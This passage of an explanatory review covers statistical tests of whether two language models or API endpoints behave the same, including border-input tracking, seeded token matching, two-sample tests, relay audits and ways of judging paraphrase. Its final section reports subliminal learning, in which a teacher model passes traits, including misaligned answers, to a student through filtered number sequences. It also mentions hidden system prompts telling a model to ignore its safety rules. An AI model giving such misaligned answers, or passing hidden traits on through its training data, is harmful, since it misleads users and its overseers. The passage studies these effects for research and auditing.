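At a temperature of 1, a tester would need hundreds of thousands of samples to detect the change reliably on either prompt. At 0.001, a few samples are enough if the tokens were tied, but no realistic number is enough if one token had a clear lead.

Chauvin and colleagues prove a theorem that describes this contrast. For two tokens, it comes down to a simple formula. Let p be the probability of one token and 1 − p that of the other, T the temperature, and d the amount by which the change moves one score relative to the other. The squared ratio of signal to noise is then

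p(1 − p) × d² / T²

For small changes, the number of samples a test needs is inversely proportional to this quantity. If the tokens are tied, p(1 − p) is ¼ at every temperature, so the ratio grows without limit as T approaches 0, unless the change moves both scores equally, which makes d zero. If one token leads by a gap g, p(1 − p) is approximately e^(−g/T), which shrinks much faster than T², so the ratio falls to 0.

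The theorem also explains why greedy comparisons can both miss differences between models and exaggerate them. When one token is clearly the most probable at each step, small changes to the model leave the greedy output the same. On a border input, where the top tokens are tied at some step, the slightest change to the model or a rounding error can change the output.

Chauvin and colleagues found many exact ties, even though scores can take so many values that ties should almost never happen. They attribute the ties to limited precision and to the run-to-run variation described above. Their method, Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), finds border inputs by sending many random, very short prompts, each three times at temperature 0, and keeping those that produce more than one first token. If two tokens are tied and equally likely to be chosen, three samples include both three quarters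 of the time. Missing a tie hardly matters because new prompts are easy to try.

B3IT then samples up to five of these prompts 50 times each to get a reference. To check for a change later, it samples each prompt three times and measures the average total variation distance from the reference. One prompt would not be enough, because a prompt with an even tie gives the same token three times in a row a quarter of the time even when nothing has changed. All five prompts do this in only about one in 1,000 checks.

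To evaluate B3IT, Chauvin and colleagues made small changes to nine open-weight models by training them further, deleting weights or adding noise to the weights. They scored each test by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that it ranks a changed model as more suspicious than an unchanged one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test. B3IT reached 0.9 for $2.20 a year, with hourly checks at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The best rival that also needed only output text, a greedy version of the test by Gao and colleagues, reached 0.88 for $67 a year. B3IT still scored 0.87 when the only change was a single step of further training on one example.

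They looked for border inputs at 131 commercial endpoints, each a particular model offered by a particular provider, covering 78 models and 34 providers. Using up to 2,000 candidate prompts, they found at least one border input at 78 per cent of the endpoints. The method failed for two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because the first token was not visible.

They also monitored 53 endpoints from an earlier selection once a day for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. The public log of Together AI, a company that hosts models, confirms one of these changes. The company had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different 14-billion-parameter model. Hourly monitoring would have cost about $0.52 per endpoint per year.

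An alarm from B3IT means that something changed, possibly the weights, system prompt, software or hardware, but the change may not matter. B3IT often detects a single step of training on one example, which will rarely alter anything that users would call character. The test is even less useful for comparing a model with its successor. Endpoints that serve the same model tend to share border inputs, but different models share hardly any, so the test would mostly confirm that the weights are new.

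### Matching tokens under a shared seed

Greedy decoding makes outputs comparable by removing chance. A tester can also make them comparable by giving both systems the same random numbers. Software calculates its random numbers from a starting number called a *seed*, so the same seed gives the same numbers. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) uses this to check whether a provider runs the model it advertises.

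Their method relies on a common way of sampling. The software multiplies a random number by the temperature, adds the result to a token's score, and does the same with a new random number for every other token. It then outputs the token with the highest total. This selects each token with exactly its intended probability. Fixing the seed fixes the random numbers, so the output then depends only on the scores.

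The verifier needs a trusted copy of the model and must know the provider's sampling software, settings and seed. It reads the provider's finished answer in a single pass, which takes less compute than generating it. At each position, it works out which token it would have chosen after the same preceding text. If the provider's token is the same, the position scores 0. Otherwise, the score is the difference between the two tokens' totals, up to a maximum. Token-DiFR is the average score over many tokens.

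This avoids two weaknesses of comparing whole greedy answers. A flip doesn't affect the rest of the comparison, because the verifier always continues from the provider's text. And a near-tie adds much less to the score than a token that the verifier would never have chosen.

A high share of matching tokens does not by itself show that two models have the same weights. When the provider ran the correct model on different hardware or software, about 99 per cent of tokens matched for the two smaller of the three models tested, and 95 to 98 per cent for the largest. But 92 to 93 per cent still matched when the provider had quantized the weights to 4 bits, and 76 to 85 per cent when it used the wrong seed. The shares stay high because much of a typical text is so predictable that almost any random numbers lead to the same token.

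Token-DiFR identified the 4-bit models with an AUC above 0.999 after 300 tokens because it takes the size of each mismatch into account. It needed about 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect subtler changes, such as storing some of the model's intermediate results in 8 bits. The test was less reliable when the correct set-ups varied a lot. On the largest model, it could not distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from the specified 1.0 once the verifier had to accept several types of hardware as correct. Scoring the rare large mismatches separately can help in such cases.

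At temperature 0, the provider has no random numbers to share, so anyone with the published weights can run the check. Karvonen and colleagues audited five providers of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, using 2,000 prompts for each. Groq's outputs were close to the 16-bit reference, and SiliconFlow's were close to the 8-bit version it advertised. The other three differed more. Two of them were using an older conversation format with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of the difference, so a large difference did not necessarily mean a worse model.

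A dishonest provider could also pass by running the correct model only for requests at temperature 0. Even an honest provider's greedy output may not represent its ordinary service. Chauvin and colleagues noticed that many endpoints behaved differently at exactly 0 than at temperatures just above it, perhaps because the software treats 0 as a special case.

Token-DiFR verifies that a particular set of weights, with particular settings, produced a text. Outsiders cannot apply it to models with secret weights, and a successor model would fail it no matter how closely its character resembled its predecessor's. It is stricter than sampling equivalence in one respect. Suppose two programs each output "yes" half the time and "no" half the time. One draws a number between 0 and 1 and outputs "yes" if it is below 0.5, while the other adds random numbers to the two scores and picks the answer with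 the higher total. With the same seed, they can give different answers to the same question, although their probabilities are identical.

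## How can two models be shown to have different sampling distributions?

Sampling equivalence requires every possible answer to have the same probability under both models. To refute it, a tester needs evidence that at least one answer is more probable under one model than the other.

### How small differences add up

Statisticians use the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* to measure how small differences per token add up over a long answer. It is the average, over outcomes drawn from model A, of the natural logarithm of the ratio of A's probability for that outcome to model B's. It is measured in nats and is 0 when the distributions are identical.

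The logarithm turns the product of token probabilities into a sum, so the divergence between two models' whole answers is the sum of the average divergences at each token. If the models are 0.001 nats apart at each of 1,000 tokens, their answers are 1 nat apart. Pinsker's inequality then limits the total variation distance:

distance ≤ √(KL divergence / 2) = √(1/2) ≈ 0.71

Suppose that every token is "yes" or "no", and that A picks "yes" with probability 0.5 and B with probability 0.522. The divergence is then about 0.001 nats per token. A judge who sees one token and guesses which model wrote it will be right 51 per cent of the time. A judge who sees 1,000 tokens can count the yeses, which average 500 for A and about 522 for B, with a standard deviation of about 16 for each. The total variation distance is now about 0.52, and the judge is right 76 per cent of the time. Pinsker's inequality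 gives an upper limit of 0.71 on this distance. That is far more informative here than the limit of almost 1 found by multiplying together the chances that the two models agree on each token.

A long answer therefore contains a lot of evidence about which model wrote it, but using that evidence requires knowing the probability each model gives the answer. Customers of a commercial service usually see only the text. They also cannot estimate the probabilities by counting how often each answer appears, since a sample of long answers may not contain the same text twice.

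### A test that compares answers in pairs

Model Equality Testing, the method that Gao and colleagues used to audit commercial Llama services, avoids counting by measuring how similar the answers are. It is a *two-sample test*, a procedure for deciding whether two sets of observations could have come from the same distribution. It has four steps:

1. Collect answers from both models to the same prompts. In the main experiments, 25 prompts each asked for the continuation of a snippet from Wikipedia in one of five languages. Each model gave 250 answers of up to 50 tokens at a temperature of 1, or about ten per prompt.
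2. Score the similarity of every pair of answers to the same prompt. The most effective score counts the positions at which both answers have the same token.
3. Add the average similarity among A's answers to the average similarity among B's, and subtract twice the average similarity between A's answers and B's. If the models are the same, an answer resembles the other model's answers as much as its own model's, and the result is close to 0. Statisticians call this quantity the *maximum mean discrepancy*.
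4. Work out how often a result at least this large would arise if the models were the same. This frequency is the p-value. The tester can draw both sets from the reference model many times over, or shuffle all the collected answers into two random groups and recalculate. If the p-value is below a threshold such as 0.05, the tester concludes that the models differ.

The clinic's two receptionists can show the arithmetic. Suppose that each answers the question about closing time three times:

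| Receptionist A | Receptionist B |
|---|---|
| We close at six | Doors shut at six |
| We close at six | We shut at six |
| We shut at six | Doors shut at six |

The score for a pair of answers is the share of their four words that match. The average score is 0.83 among A's answers, 0.83 among B's, and 0.67 between the two, so the statistic is 0.83 + 0.83 − 2 × 0.67, or about 0.33. There are 20 ways to assign three of the six answers to A and the rest to B, and four of them give a statistic at least as large. The p-value is therefore 0.2, which is too high to conclude from so few answers that the models differ.

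With ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4 per cent against quantized and watermarked versions of five models. Gao and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, training it a little further on 1,000 new examples. After one pass through the examples, or 42 small weight updates, the test detected the change more than half the time, even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. A developer who fine-tunes a model on one subject should therefore expect its answers on other subjects to shift too.

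Entirely different models may have different vocabularies, so to compare them the test uses characters instead of tokens. It then distinguished nearly every pair among 13 models in every trial. The exceptions were pairs of Llama models. The test detected the difference between Llama 3 8B and its successor, Llama 3.1 8B, only 76 per cent of the time, and that between the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 only 75 per cent of the time. A negative result therefore does not prove that two models are the same.

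The audit of commercial services, which flagged 11 of 31, used stricter rules. A service counted as different only if it differed from the published weights in both 32-bit and 16-bit arithmetic, at a threshold of 0.01, in at least half of ten repeated tests. Each test cost less than a dollar. All of the search company Perplexity's endpoints failed. On the Wikipedia prompts, its version of Llama 3 8B was as far from the published weights as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Its answers also seemed less varied. In three sample continuations of a text about a book of film interviews, Perplexity's model named the same publisher and year every time, while the published weights gave different details each time.

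### The similarity score decides what the test can find

A tester who scores similarity by position can miss a difference completely. Suppose two models answer the question "Do we still need this backup?" with two tokens:

| Answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| "Needed: keep" | 0.5 | 0 |
| "Unneeded: delete" | 0.5 | 0 |
| "Needed: delete" | 0 | 0.5 |
| "Unneeded: keep" | 0 | 0.5 |

The models have no answer in common, so their total variation distance is 1, and B's advice is absurd. But each model begins with "Needed" half the time and ends with "keep" half the time, so two answers match in half their positions on average, whether they come from the same model or different models. The expected statistic is therefore 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0, no matter how many answers are collected.

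An exact-match score, which is 1 for identical texts and 0 otherwise, would distinguish these two models immediately. In theory, it can detect any difference if the sample is large enough. In practice, ten answers of 50 tokens may all be different, in which case every score is 0 and the test cannot detect a difference. Position-by-position scoring is not guaranteed to detect every difference, but it has much higher power against the changes that providers actually make. Gao and colleagues also describe a score that depends only on whether an answer passes an automatic check, such as running a piece of code. With this score, the test detects only differences in how often the models pass the check.

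The score determines which grade of equivalence the procedure tests. If the score were 1 for two answers with the same meaning and 0 otherwise, the procedure would test for paraphrase equivalence. The receptionists' answers would then always give a statistic of 0, because they all mean the same thing.

### Testing with one answer per prompt

A dishonest provider could notice when a customer keeps sending the same prompt, and use the genuine model for those requests. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, avoid this by sending each prompt to the service only once. They use ordinary questions from a public collection of ChatGPT conversations and draw 100 answers to each question from their own copy of the genuine model.

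They then score each answer. For every token, they look up its rank in their copy's list of next tokens, where 1 is the most probable, and average the logarithms of the ranks. An answer full of unlikely tokens gets a high score. The service's answer has position 0.30 if it scores higher than 30 of the 100 reference answers. When the service runs the same model, these positions spread evenly between 0 and 1 over many prompts. If it runs a cheaper version that picks unlikely tokens more often, they bunch up towards 1. A standard test measures how far the positions depart from an even spread.

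Zhu and colleagues simulated providers that secretly sent part of their traffic to a substitute model. They measured the power of each test at every share from 0 to 100 per cent and averaged the results. A test that could not tell the models apart would score about 0.05 at a threshold of 0.05, because that is its false-alarm rate. With 100 requests per audit, the rank test scored between 0.39 and 0.64 against models quantized to 4 bits, and the test by Gao and colleagues scored between 0.21 and 0.63. Hidden system prompts that told the model to ignore its safety rules were easier to detect, and the rank test scored 0.86 to 0.90 on them. But on 8-bit versions of two of the three models, the rank test scored only 0.05, the same as its false-alarm rate.

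They also compared the model with itself, running the "service" copy on a different type of GPU. The rank test flagged a difference in 6 to 9 per cent of trials and the other test in 8 to 14 per cent, somewhat more than the intended 5 per cent. Rounding differences between the chips may be one reason.

One of the real services that Zhu and colleagues tested, a Mistral model hosted by Hugging Face, failed the position-by-position test in every trial but passed the rank test. The service left out the space at the start of each answer, which moved every later character by one position. When they put the space back, the failure rate fell to 21 per cent. The rank test has two weaknesses. It needs the model's weights, and it compresses a whole answer into one number, so two models whose answers differ but receive the same range of scores will pass.

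### Reading the probabilities directly

Estimating a probability near one half to within a percentage point takes nearly 10,000 samples. Some services make this sampling unnecessary by returning the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens along with the text. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found that 23 per cent of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to hundreds of models, returned log probabilities.

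Their test sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token. Rounding makes the reported values vary slightly between requests, so the tester repeats the request, averages the value for each token, and compares the averages from two periods. Shuffling the requests between the periods gives the p-value, as before. To compare methods, Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered versions of each of five open-weight models, some with only one step of extra training. Their test had an AUC of 0.915, against 0.670 for the test by Gao and colleagues. At OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, running it every hour would cost $0.14 a year instead of $146. It reliably detected the deletion of about one weight in a thousand, while the older test did so only when half the weights were deleted.

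Between June and December 2025, they monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers hourly, some for only part of the period, and found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints. Of the suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models, whose users might expect them to stay the same. They found none at the 19 OpenAI endpoints. The researchers set a high threshold for an alarm, but could not confirm what had happened. Two of the four providers they asked did not reply, and the other two declined to give details.

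As with border inputs, an alarm doesn't show whether the model or the hardware changed. In one case, the tokens changed while the probabilities stayed the same, probably because the provider had changed only how the software turns tokens into text. The test can also miss a change that doesn't affect the first token, such as a setting that makes long answers end sooner.

### Asking for a colour or a number

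Many people now buy access to language models from relays, services that resell other companies' models through one interface. A relay can save money by answering with a cheaper model than the customer paid for. Miao, Huang and colleagues (*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, October 2026) test for this without access to weights or probabilities. They ask the model to choose from a short list, such as letters, numbers or colours. Language models are bad at choosing at random, and each favours different options.

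The method uses five such questions. The tester first asks each one 1,000 times through a trusted source, such as the developer's own service, and stores the counts. To audit the relay, the tester asks it each question 50 times and tests whether the two sets of counts could come from the same distribution. The tester then combines the five p-values, giving most weight to the smallest, so that four questions showing no difference don't mask a clear difference on the fifth.

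Miao and colleagues applied this to 16 recent models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, with each model posing as each of the others, for a total of 240 combinations. For the four claimed models examined in more detail, an audit of 250 requests was correct more than 99.5 per cent of the time and cost between $0.003 and $0.048. The method depends on short lists of options, because a few hundred requests are enough to estimate the probability of each colour but far too few to estimate the probability of each paragraph.

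The same sensitivity produces alarms when the relay serves the right model. In a separate experiment, the relay kept the claimed model but changed its settings or system prompt in 26 ways. When it told DeepSeek Flash to answer directly, in lower case or in a particular format, at least 99 per cent of audits rejected the claim that the systems were the same. Every audit of GPT-6 Sol rejected the claim under the largest changes, such as giving the model a persona. Small changes affected Claude Sonnet 5.5 less, leading to rejection in at most 31 per cent of audits. The method compares deployed systems, so its results are weak evidence about the weights unless the tester knows that the settings match.

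### Sameness by construction

Samples cannot prove that two systems have exactly the same distribution, but a mathematical argument sometimes can. The best-known case is *speculative decoding*, which Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022) introduced in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* to make a large model faster.

A small, fast model drafts several tokens, and the large model then checks all of them at once, which takes about as long as producing one token. Let p and q be the probabilities that the large and small models give a token. The software keeps a drafted token if p is at least as large as q, and otherwise keeps it with probability p/q. After a rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement from the tokens for which p exceeds q, in proportion to p − q.

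Suppose the large model gives "yes" and "no" probability 0.5 each, while the small model gives them 0.7 and 0.3. The software keeps a drafted "yes" with probability 0.5/0.7, so the final answer is "yes" with probability 0.7 × 0.5/0.7 = 0.5. It always keeps a drafted "no" and replaces every rejected "yes" with "no", so the final answer is "no" with probability 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. These are exactly the large model's probabilities.

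The software keeps 80 per cent of drafts here, and the distance between the two models is 0.2. Leviathan and colleagues prove that these two numbers always add up to 1. A poor draft model therefore slows the system down but doesn't change its output distribution. In one translation task, they replaced the small model with a table that predicts each token from the one before it. The software accepted only about 20 per cent of the table's suggestions, but the output distribution was still that of the large model, and the system ran about 1.25 times as fast as the large model alone. With a proper draft model, it ran two to three times as fast.

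A particular run will usually produce different tokens from ordinary sampling with the same seed, because the software uses its random numbers differently. A check that replays the provider's random choices has to follow the same accept-and-reject procedure, and Karvonen and colleagues sketch how to adapt their check. Under greedy decoding, which involves no randomness, the two methods give the same tokens apart from rounding effects. The proof covers the procedure but not the program that implements it, so a mistake in the code can still change the distribution.

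### The same weights behaving differently

Users noticed several such mistakes at Anthropic in 2025. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the software and servers that ran its Claude models that August and September. None of them involved new weights.

In one, the company's software sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. This began on 5 August and at first affected 0.8 per cent of requests, but a routine change in how the company spread its traffic raised the share to 16 per cent in the worst hour, on 31 August. In another, a faulty setting on some servers occasionally gave high probabilities to tokens that should have been very unlikely. Some users who wrote in English got replies containing Thai or Chinese characters, and some code had obvious syntax errors.

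The remaining fault was in the step that selects the most probable tokens before sampling. A fast approximate method sometimes returned completely wrong tokens, depending on the batch size and on incidental details such as whether debugging tools were on. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the problem until August 2025, when engineers removed it because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause. Anthropic confirmed that this fault affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and thought it might have affected two other models.

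The misrouted requests show how an average can hide a difference. If 0.8 per cent of requests go to the wrong servers, the service as a whole is at most 0.008 from its normal distribution, however bad those servers are. An audit of 250 requests would reach those servers about twice. But the routing was "sticky", so if a user's first request went to the wrong server, the follow-ups were likely to go there too. About 30 per cent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in that period had at least one message misrouted, and for some of them the difference was much larger than the average suggests.

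Anthropic's own evaluations did not pick up the decline that users reported, partly, the company says, because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A reply with a stray Thai word in the middle can get full marks on a benchmark that scores only the final answer, although any comparison of the exact text would show a difference. Anthropic has since added a check for unexpected characters and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve its users.

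### What a detected difference shows

A small p-value is evidence that two distributions differ, but it does not measure how much, because with enough samples even a tiny difference produces a small p-value. Models from separate training runs always differ somewhere, so a large enough test on suitable prompts will distinguish any two of them.

The statistic in the test by Gao and colleagues estimates a distance, so it gives some idea of the size of a difference. To check whether this distance predicts a difference in quality, they compared it with the gap in accuracy on a set of programming tasks. The correlation was moderate, with the distance accounting for about 39 per cent of the variation in the accuracy gap (R² = 0.392). Some pairs produced very different text but had similar accuracy because both models failed almost every task. In one such pair, one model wrote faulty code and the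 other wrote nonsense.

The distance can also exaggerate the difference between two models, as with the missing space, or understate it if they differ only on rare but very important requests. Chauvin and colleagues therefore suggest using their test as a cheap alarm to prompt further investigation. A developer who has just trained a successor needs to know whether the new model differs in its wording, the substance of its answers or its choices, and comparing exact texts cannot separate these.

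## Can two models be the same up to paraphrase?

Testing whether two models are equivalent up to paraphrase requires deciding which answers have the same meaning. Researchers mainly check whether the answers entail each other, measure the distance between numerical representations of them, or ask another language model to judge.

### Three ways to judge sameness of meaning

One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "The clinic closes at six" entails "The clinic is closed at seven", but not the other way round, since the clinic might close at five. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) treat two answers as having the same meaning if each entails the other. They used this to detect invented answers, on the principle that a model is probably guessing if its answers to one question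 have many different meanings.

Min, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *Propaganda AI*, used the same rule to compare models. They collected six answers to each of 360 prompts from each of five models, and used a smaller language model to check which answers entailed each other. They then took one answer from each model's largest class as its main answer and checked whether the main answers agreed. This comparison has the same weakness as greedy decoding, but at the level of meaning. A model that gives some advice in four answers out of six has the same main answer as a model that gives it every time.

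The entailment rule is also strict about detail. It counts "We close at six" and "We close at six, and there is parking behind the building" as different, because the first does not entail the second. Two long answers will nearly always differ in some such detail. The rule does not apply directly to questions, offers or commands, because they are neither true nor false.

The distance between two texts' embeddings can serve as a measure of how much they differ in meaning. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text, and the network is trained to give texts with similar meanings similar lists. This method takes little compute and works for texts of any kind. But embeddings also reflect topic, style and length. "Take the tablets with food" and "Don't take the tablets with food" share almost every word and may have similar embeddings, although they give opposite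 advice.

Two very different texts can also describe the same event. In *Are all LLMs the same?*, Kayser-Bril (2025) asked three companies' models to list 200 dates in world history. Some lists had the entry "First successful atomic bomb used in warfare" and others "Enola Gay takes off for Hiroshima". He got around the difference in wording by matching entries by date, which is only possible for answers that contain something like a date.

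*A judge model.* A tester can also ask a language model whether both answers mean the same. The judge can take the question into account and follow instructions about which differences to ignore. But it is itself a language model, and its verdicts can depend on irrelevant details. In *Testing for LLM response differences*, Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025) asked Llama 3 8B whether the statistician "RA Fisher" was great, and then about "R.A. Fisher". The probability of "yes" was about 0.87 without the full stops and 0.95 with them. (In one place the paper changes "great" to "a great man" in the second question, so the full stops may not explain the whole gap.) A judge that answers yes or no may be just as sensitive to how the tester phrases the instructions. Entailment checks have the same problem when a language model carries them out, as in the study by Min and colleagues.

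### Why "close enough" does not produce classes

Paraphrase equivalence depends on sorting answers into classes, which is possible only if, whenever A means the same as B, and B the same as C, A also means the same as C. Strict entailment in both directions has this property, which is called transitivity. Looser judgements do not. Suppose that somebody asks whether to lend a brother some money, and four answers come back:

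- A: "Lend him the money."
- B: "Lend him the money if you can spare it."
- C: "Don't lend him the money unless you can spare it."
- D: "Don't lend him the money."

A reasonable judge might accept A and B as the same advice, since most people would read A as assuming the money is available. B and C differ mainly in tone. C and D are close if the judge thinks few people can spare the money, but A and D contradict each other.

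Software can turn these verdicts into classes in several ways, all of them bad. If it links every matching pair, all four answers end up in one class, so a model that always answers A counts as paraphrase equivalent to one that always answers D.

Alternatively, the software can take the answers one at a time, compare each with the first member of every existing class, and put it in the first class that matches. The result depends on the order of the answers. If the software starts with A, the classes are A with B, and C with D. If it starts with B, they are A, B and C together, and D alone. The total variation distance between a model that always answers B and one that always answers C is 1 with the first set of classes and 0 with the second, although neither the models nor the judge has changed.

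A fixed distance threshold makes verdicts of sameness repeatable, but it does not make them transitive. Suppose the embeddings of four answers lie on a line at 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and the tester treats any two answers less than 0.3 apart as the same. Each answer then matches its neighbours, but the first does not match the last.

A fixed list of meanings solves this problem. Suppose the tester gives every answer exactly one of three labels: "advises lending", "advises against" or "depends on what you can afford". The labels then define classes, with A in the first, D in the second, and B and C in the third. But the boundaries are partly arbitrary. "Lend him the money, as long as it won't leave you short" could go in the first class or the third, and a small change in how often a model adds that condition can produce a large distance. The tester can at least publish the list in advance,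 so that others can repeat the comparison or try a different list.

A tester can use a graded measure instead of classes, so that no answer can fall on the wrong side of a class boundary. One such measure is the *Wasserstein distance*, the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. With the four answers placed at 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, a model that always answers B is 0.25 from one that always answers C, and a model that always answers A is 0.75 from one that always answers D. Someone still has to decide how far apart the answers are, and because the result is a degree of similarity, a claim that the models are the same needs a tolerance.

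### The same for what purpose?

According to Dixon, no one can say whether two texts carry the same information until someone specifies what the information is for. He argues that similar embeddings, shared vocabulary or a matching label from a language model cannot settle it. He uses the statistician David Blackwell's definition, under which two sources of information about a question are equivalent if a person could simulate either one from the other without knowing the true answer. Both sources then allow equally good results in any decision that depends on the question.

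The simpler condition for two particular reports is that the ratio of their probabilities must be the same whatever the truth is. Suppose one medical test is positive for 90 per cent of ill people and 30 per cent of healthy people, and another for 60 per cent and 20 per cent. A positive result from either is three times as likely if the patient is ill, so either would raise a doctor's estimate of the probability of illness from 25 to 50 per cent. The two results give the same information about the illness, but they differ for someone who wants to know which test the laboratory used.

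This view helps with the two receptionists who say "We close at six" and "We usually close around six". The answers are equivalent for a patient who plans to come at three, but not for one who will arrive at five to six. Paraphrase equivalence on this view is still stricter than decision equivalence, because the answers must be equivalent for every decision that depends on the question, not just one.

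Dixon also describes a case in which no one has to judge meanings. If a program can recover the same structured record from two texts, they are certainly equivalent for anyone who needs only the record. "Temperature 39 C; oxygen falling" passes this check against "Oxygen falling; temperature 39 C" but fails it against "Temperature 39 C; oxygen stable". A tester could use such a check for answers with definite content, such as a dose or an appointment. It is much harder to apply to personal advice, because the tester would have to decide in advance what belongs in the record.

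### A map of 32 models

Qiao and colleagues used embeddings to compare models on a large scale. They collected one answer from each of 32 models to each of their 10,000 prompts, and an encoder turned every answer into a list of 4,096 numbers. The models came from six families: GPT, Claude, Gemini, Qwen, Llama and Mistral. The researchers measured the difference between each pair of models in three ways and checked how often a model's nearest neighbour came from its own family:

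| Measure | What it compares | Nearest neighbour in same family |
|---|---|---|
| Mean distance per prompt | the two models' answers to the same prompt, averaged over prompts | 21 of 32 |
| Compressed disagreement | one score that summarises the pattern of distances across prompts | 17 of 32 |
| Gromov–Wasserstein | how each model's answers are arranged relative to one another | 14 of 32 |

If nearest neighbours were random, about 5 of the 32 would come from the same family, so models do tend to resemble others in their family. But the resemblance is far from complete, since 11 models were closest to another company's model even on the first measure.

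The Gromov–Wasserstein measure is a poor guide to paraphrase equivalence because it does not match answers by prompt. If every prompt is a yes–no question and one model answers "yes" wherever the other answers "no", the measure is zero, because each model's answers fall into the same two groups and so have the same arrangement.

Newer models tended to be closer to models from other families (the correlation between release date and distance was about −0.52). To check that the results did not depend on the encoder, Qiao and colleagues repeated the analysis with three others, one of them 73 times smaller. The ranking of the distances between pairs barely changed, 19 to 22 models, depending on the encoder, were nearest to one from their own family, and newer models still tended to be closer to other families. The ranking was also almost the same when they compared the embeddings of every token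 instead of averaging them over each answer.

The trend has several possible interpretations. GPT-2, from 2019, is the oldest model and by far the most distant from the rest, so it probably accounts for part of the correlation. In addition, 14 of the 32 release dates are approximate. The prompts also come from benchmarks, most of which have correct answers, so models that become more accurate will give the same answers more often, even if their values and manner don't become more alike.

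None of this establishes that any two of the models are equivalent. A model's nearest neighbour may still be far from it, and the study sets no distance below which two models count as the same. Each model also answered each prompt only once, so it is unclear how much of the distance between two models is ordinary variation between answers from a single model.

Kayser-Bril's smaller experiment compared ChatGPT with itself as well as with Gemini. Two history lists from ChatGPT shared 18 events out of 100 on average, while a list from ChatGPT and one from Gemini shared 14. The two models therefore seem to differ only a little more than ChatGPT differs from itself, although the 14 shared events alone would suggest very different accounts of history. The measure is crude, since the lists ranged from 49 to 850 events before he cleaned the data.

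### Tests that ignore irrelevant variation

A statistical test can include a self-comparison. Rauba and colleagues (2024) used one to test whether a change to a prompt or model alters the substance of the answers. They sample answers before and after the change, embed them, and compute one set of similarities between pairs of original answers and another between original and new answers. If the change made no difference, the two sets should look alike. The distance between the sets measures the size of the effect, and shuffling the similarities gives a p-value.

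This ignores most differences in wording, but it can miss changes in content. Suppose a model recommends radiation therapy half the time and surgery half the time, and after an update it always recommends radiation. Two original answers match with probability 0.5, and so do an original answer and a new one. The two sets of similarities are therefore the same and the measured effect is zero, although the total variation distance is 0.5. The test by Gao and colleagues detects the change because it also uses the similarity among the new answers, which is 1. With a score of 1 for matching recommendations, its statistic is 0.5 + 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.5.

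Acharyya and colleagues deal with irrelevant variation in the prompt. An ordinary test would conclude that the two questions about Fisher get different answers, and it would be right. About 210 answers to each are enough to detect a gap of that size four times out of five. But a user who regards the questions as the same has no use for that result. They therefore replace the usual null hypothesis, that two distributions are equal, with a *composite* one: that the distribution under test matches at least one of those produced by a set of questions the user considers equivalent. For yes–no answers, the test works as follows:

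1. Draw several questions from the set and ask each one repeatedly to estimate its probability of "yes".
2. Do the same for the question under test.
3. Find the smallest gap between the tested question's estimate and any of the others.
4. Report a difference if that gap exceeds a threshold, chosen to limit false alarms.

Suppose five wordings of a question get "yes" with estimated probabilities of 0.80, 0.84, 0.87, 0.90 and 0.95. A question that gets 0.88 passes because it is 0.01 from the nearest estimate, but one that gets 0.60 is 0.20 away. More wordings cover the range better, but they also make it more likely that one estimate lands near the tested one by chance. If the total number of answers is fixed, each wording also gets fewer of them. Acharyya and colleagues derive a way to balance these effects.

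One way to compare a model with its successor is to ask the old model several wordings of a question and check whether the new model's rate of answering "yes" falls within the range of the old model's rates. A shift in the successor would then not count as a difference if a trivial rewording causes the same shift in the old model. But if the old model is erratic, and says "yes" anywhere between 30 and 90 per cent of the time depending on the wording, almost any successor will pass. The test can only show that two models differ, so passing it doesn't show that they are the same.

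### What discarding wording can miss

All these methods assume that differences in wording do not matter once the meaning is the same. That is reasonable when someone reads the answers, but it can be wrong when the answers become training data for another model. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) found this effect, which they call *subliminal learning*, in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*.

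In their main experiment, they used a system prompt to tell OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano that it loved owls. This "teacher" then produced 30,000 continuations of number sequences. The researchers kept only the correctly formatted lists of numbers and trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano, the "student", on 10,000 of them. The model named the owl as its favourite animal 12 per cent of the time before this training and more than 60 per cent of the time afterwards. Students trained on numbers from a teacher without the owl prompt showed no comparable shift.

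Teachers also passed on harmful behaviour in this way. Cloud and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code, which is known to make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They then had it write number sequences and removed 34 numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. A student trained on the remaining data gave misaligned answers to about 10 per cent of neutral questions such as "hey I feel bored", compared with none for the original GPT-4.1 and less than 1 per cent for students of harmless teachers. When the student trained instead on correct solutions to school mathematics problems, with every visibly suspect one removed, the rate was about 8 per cent.

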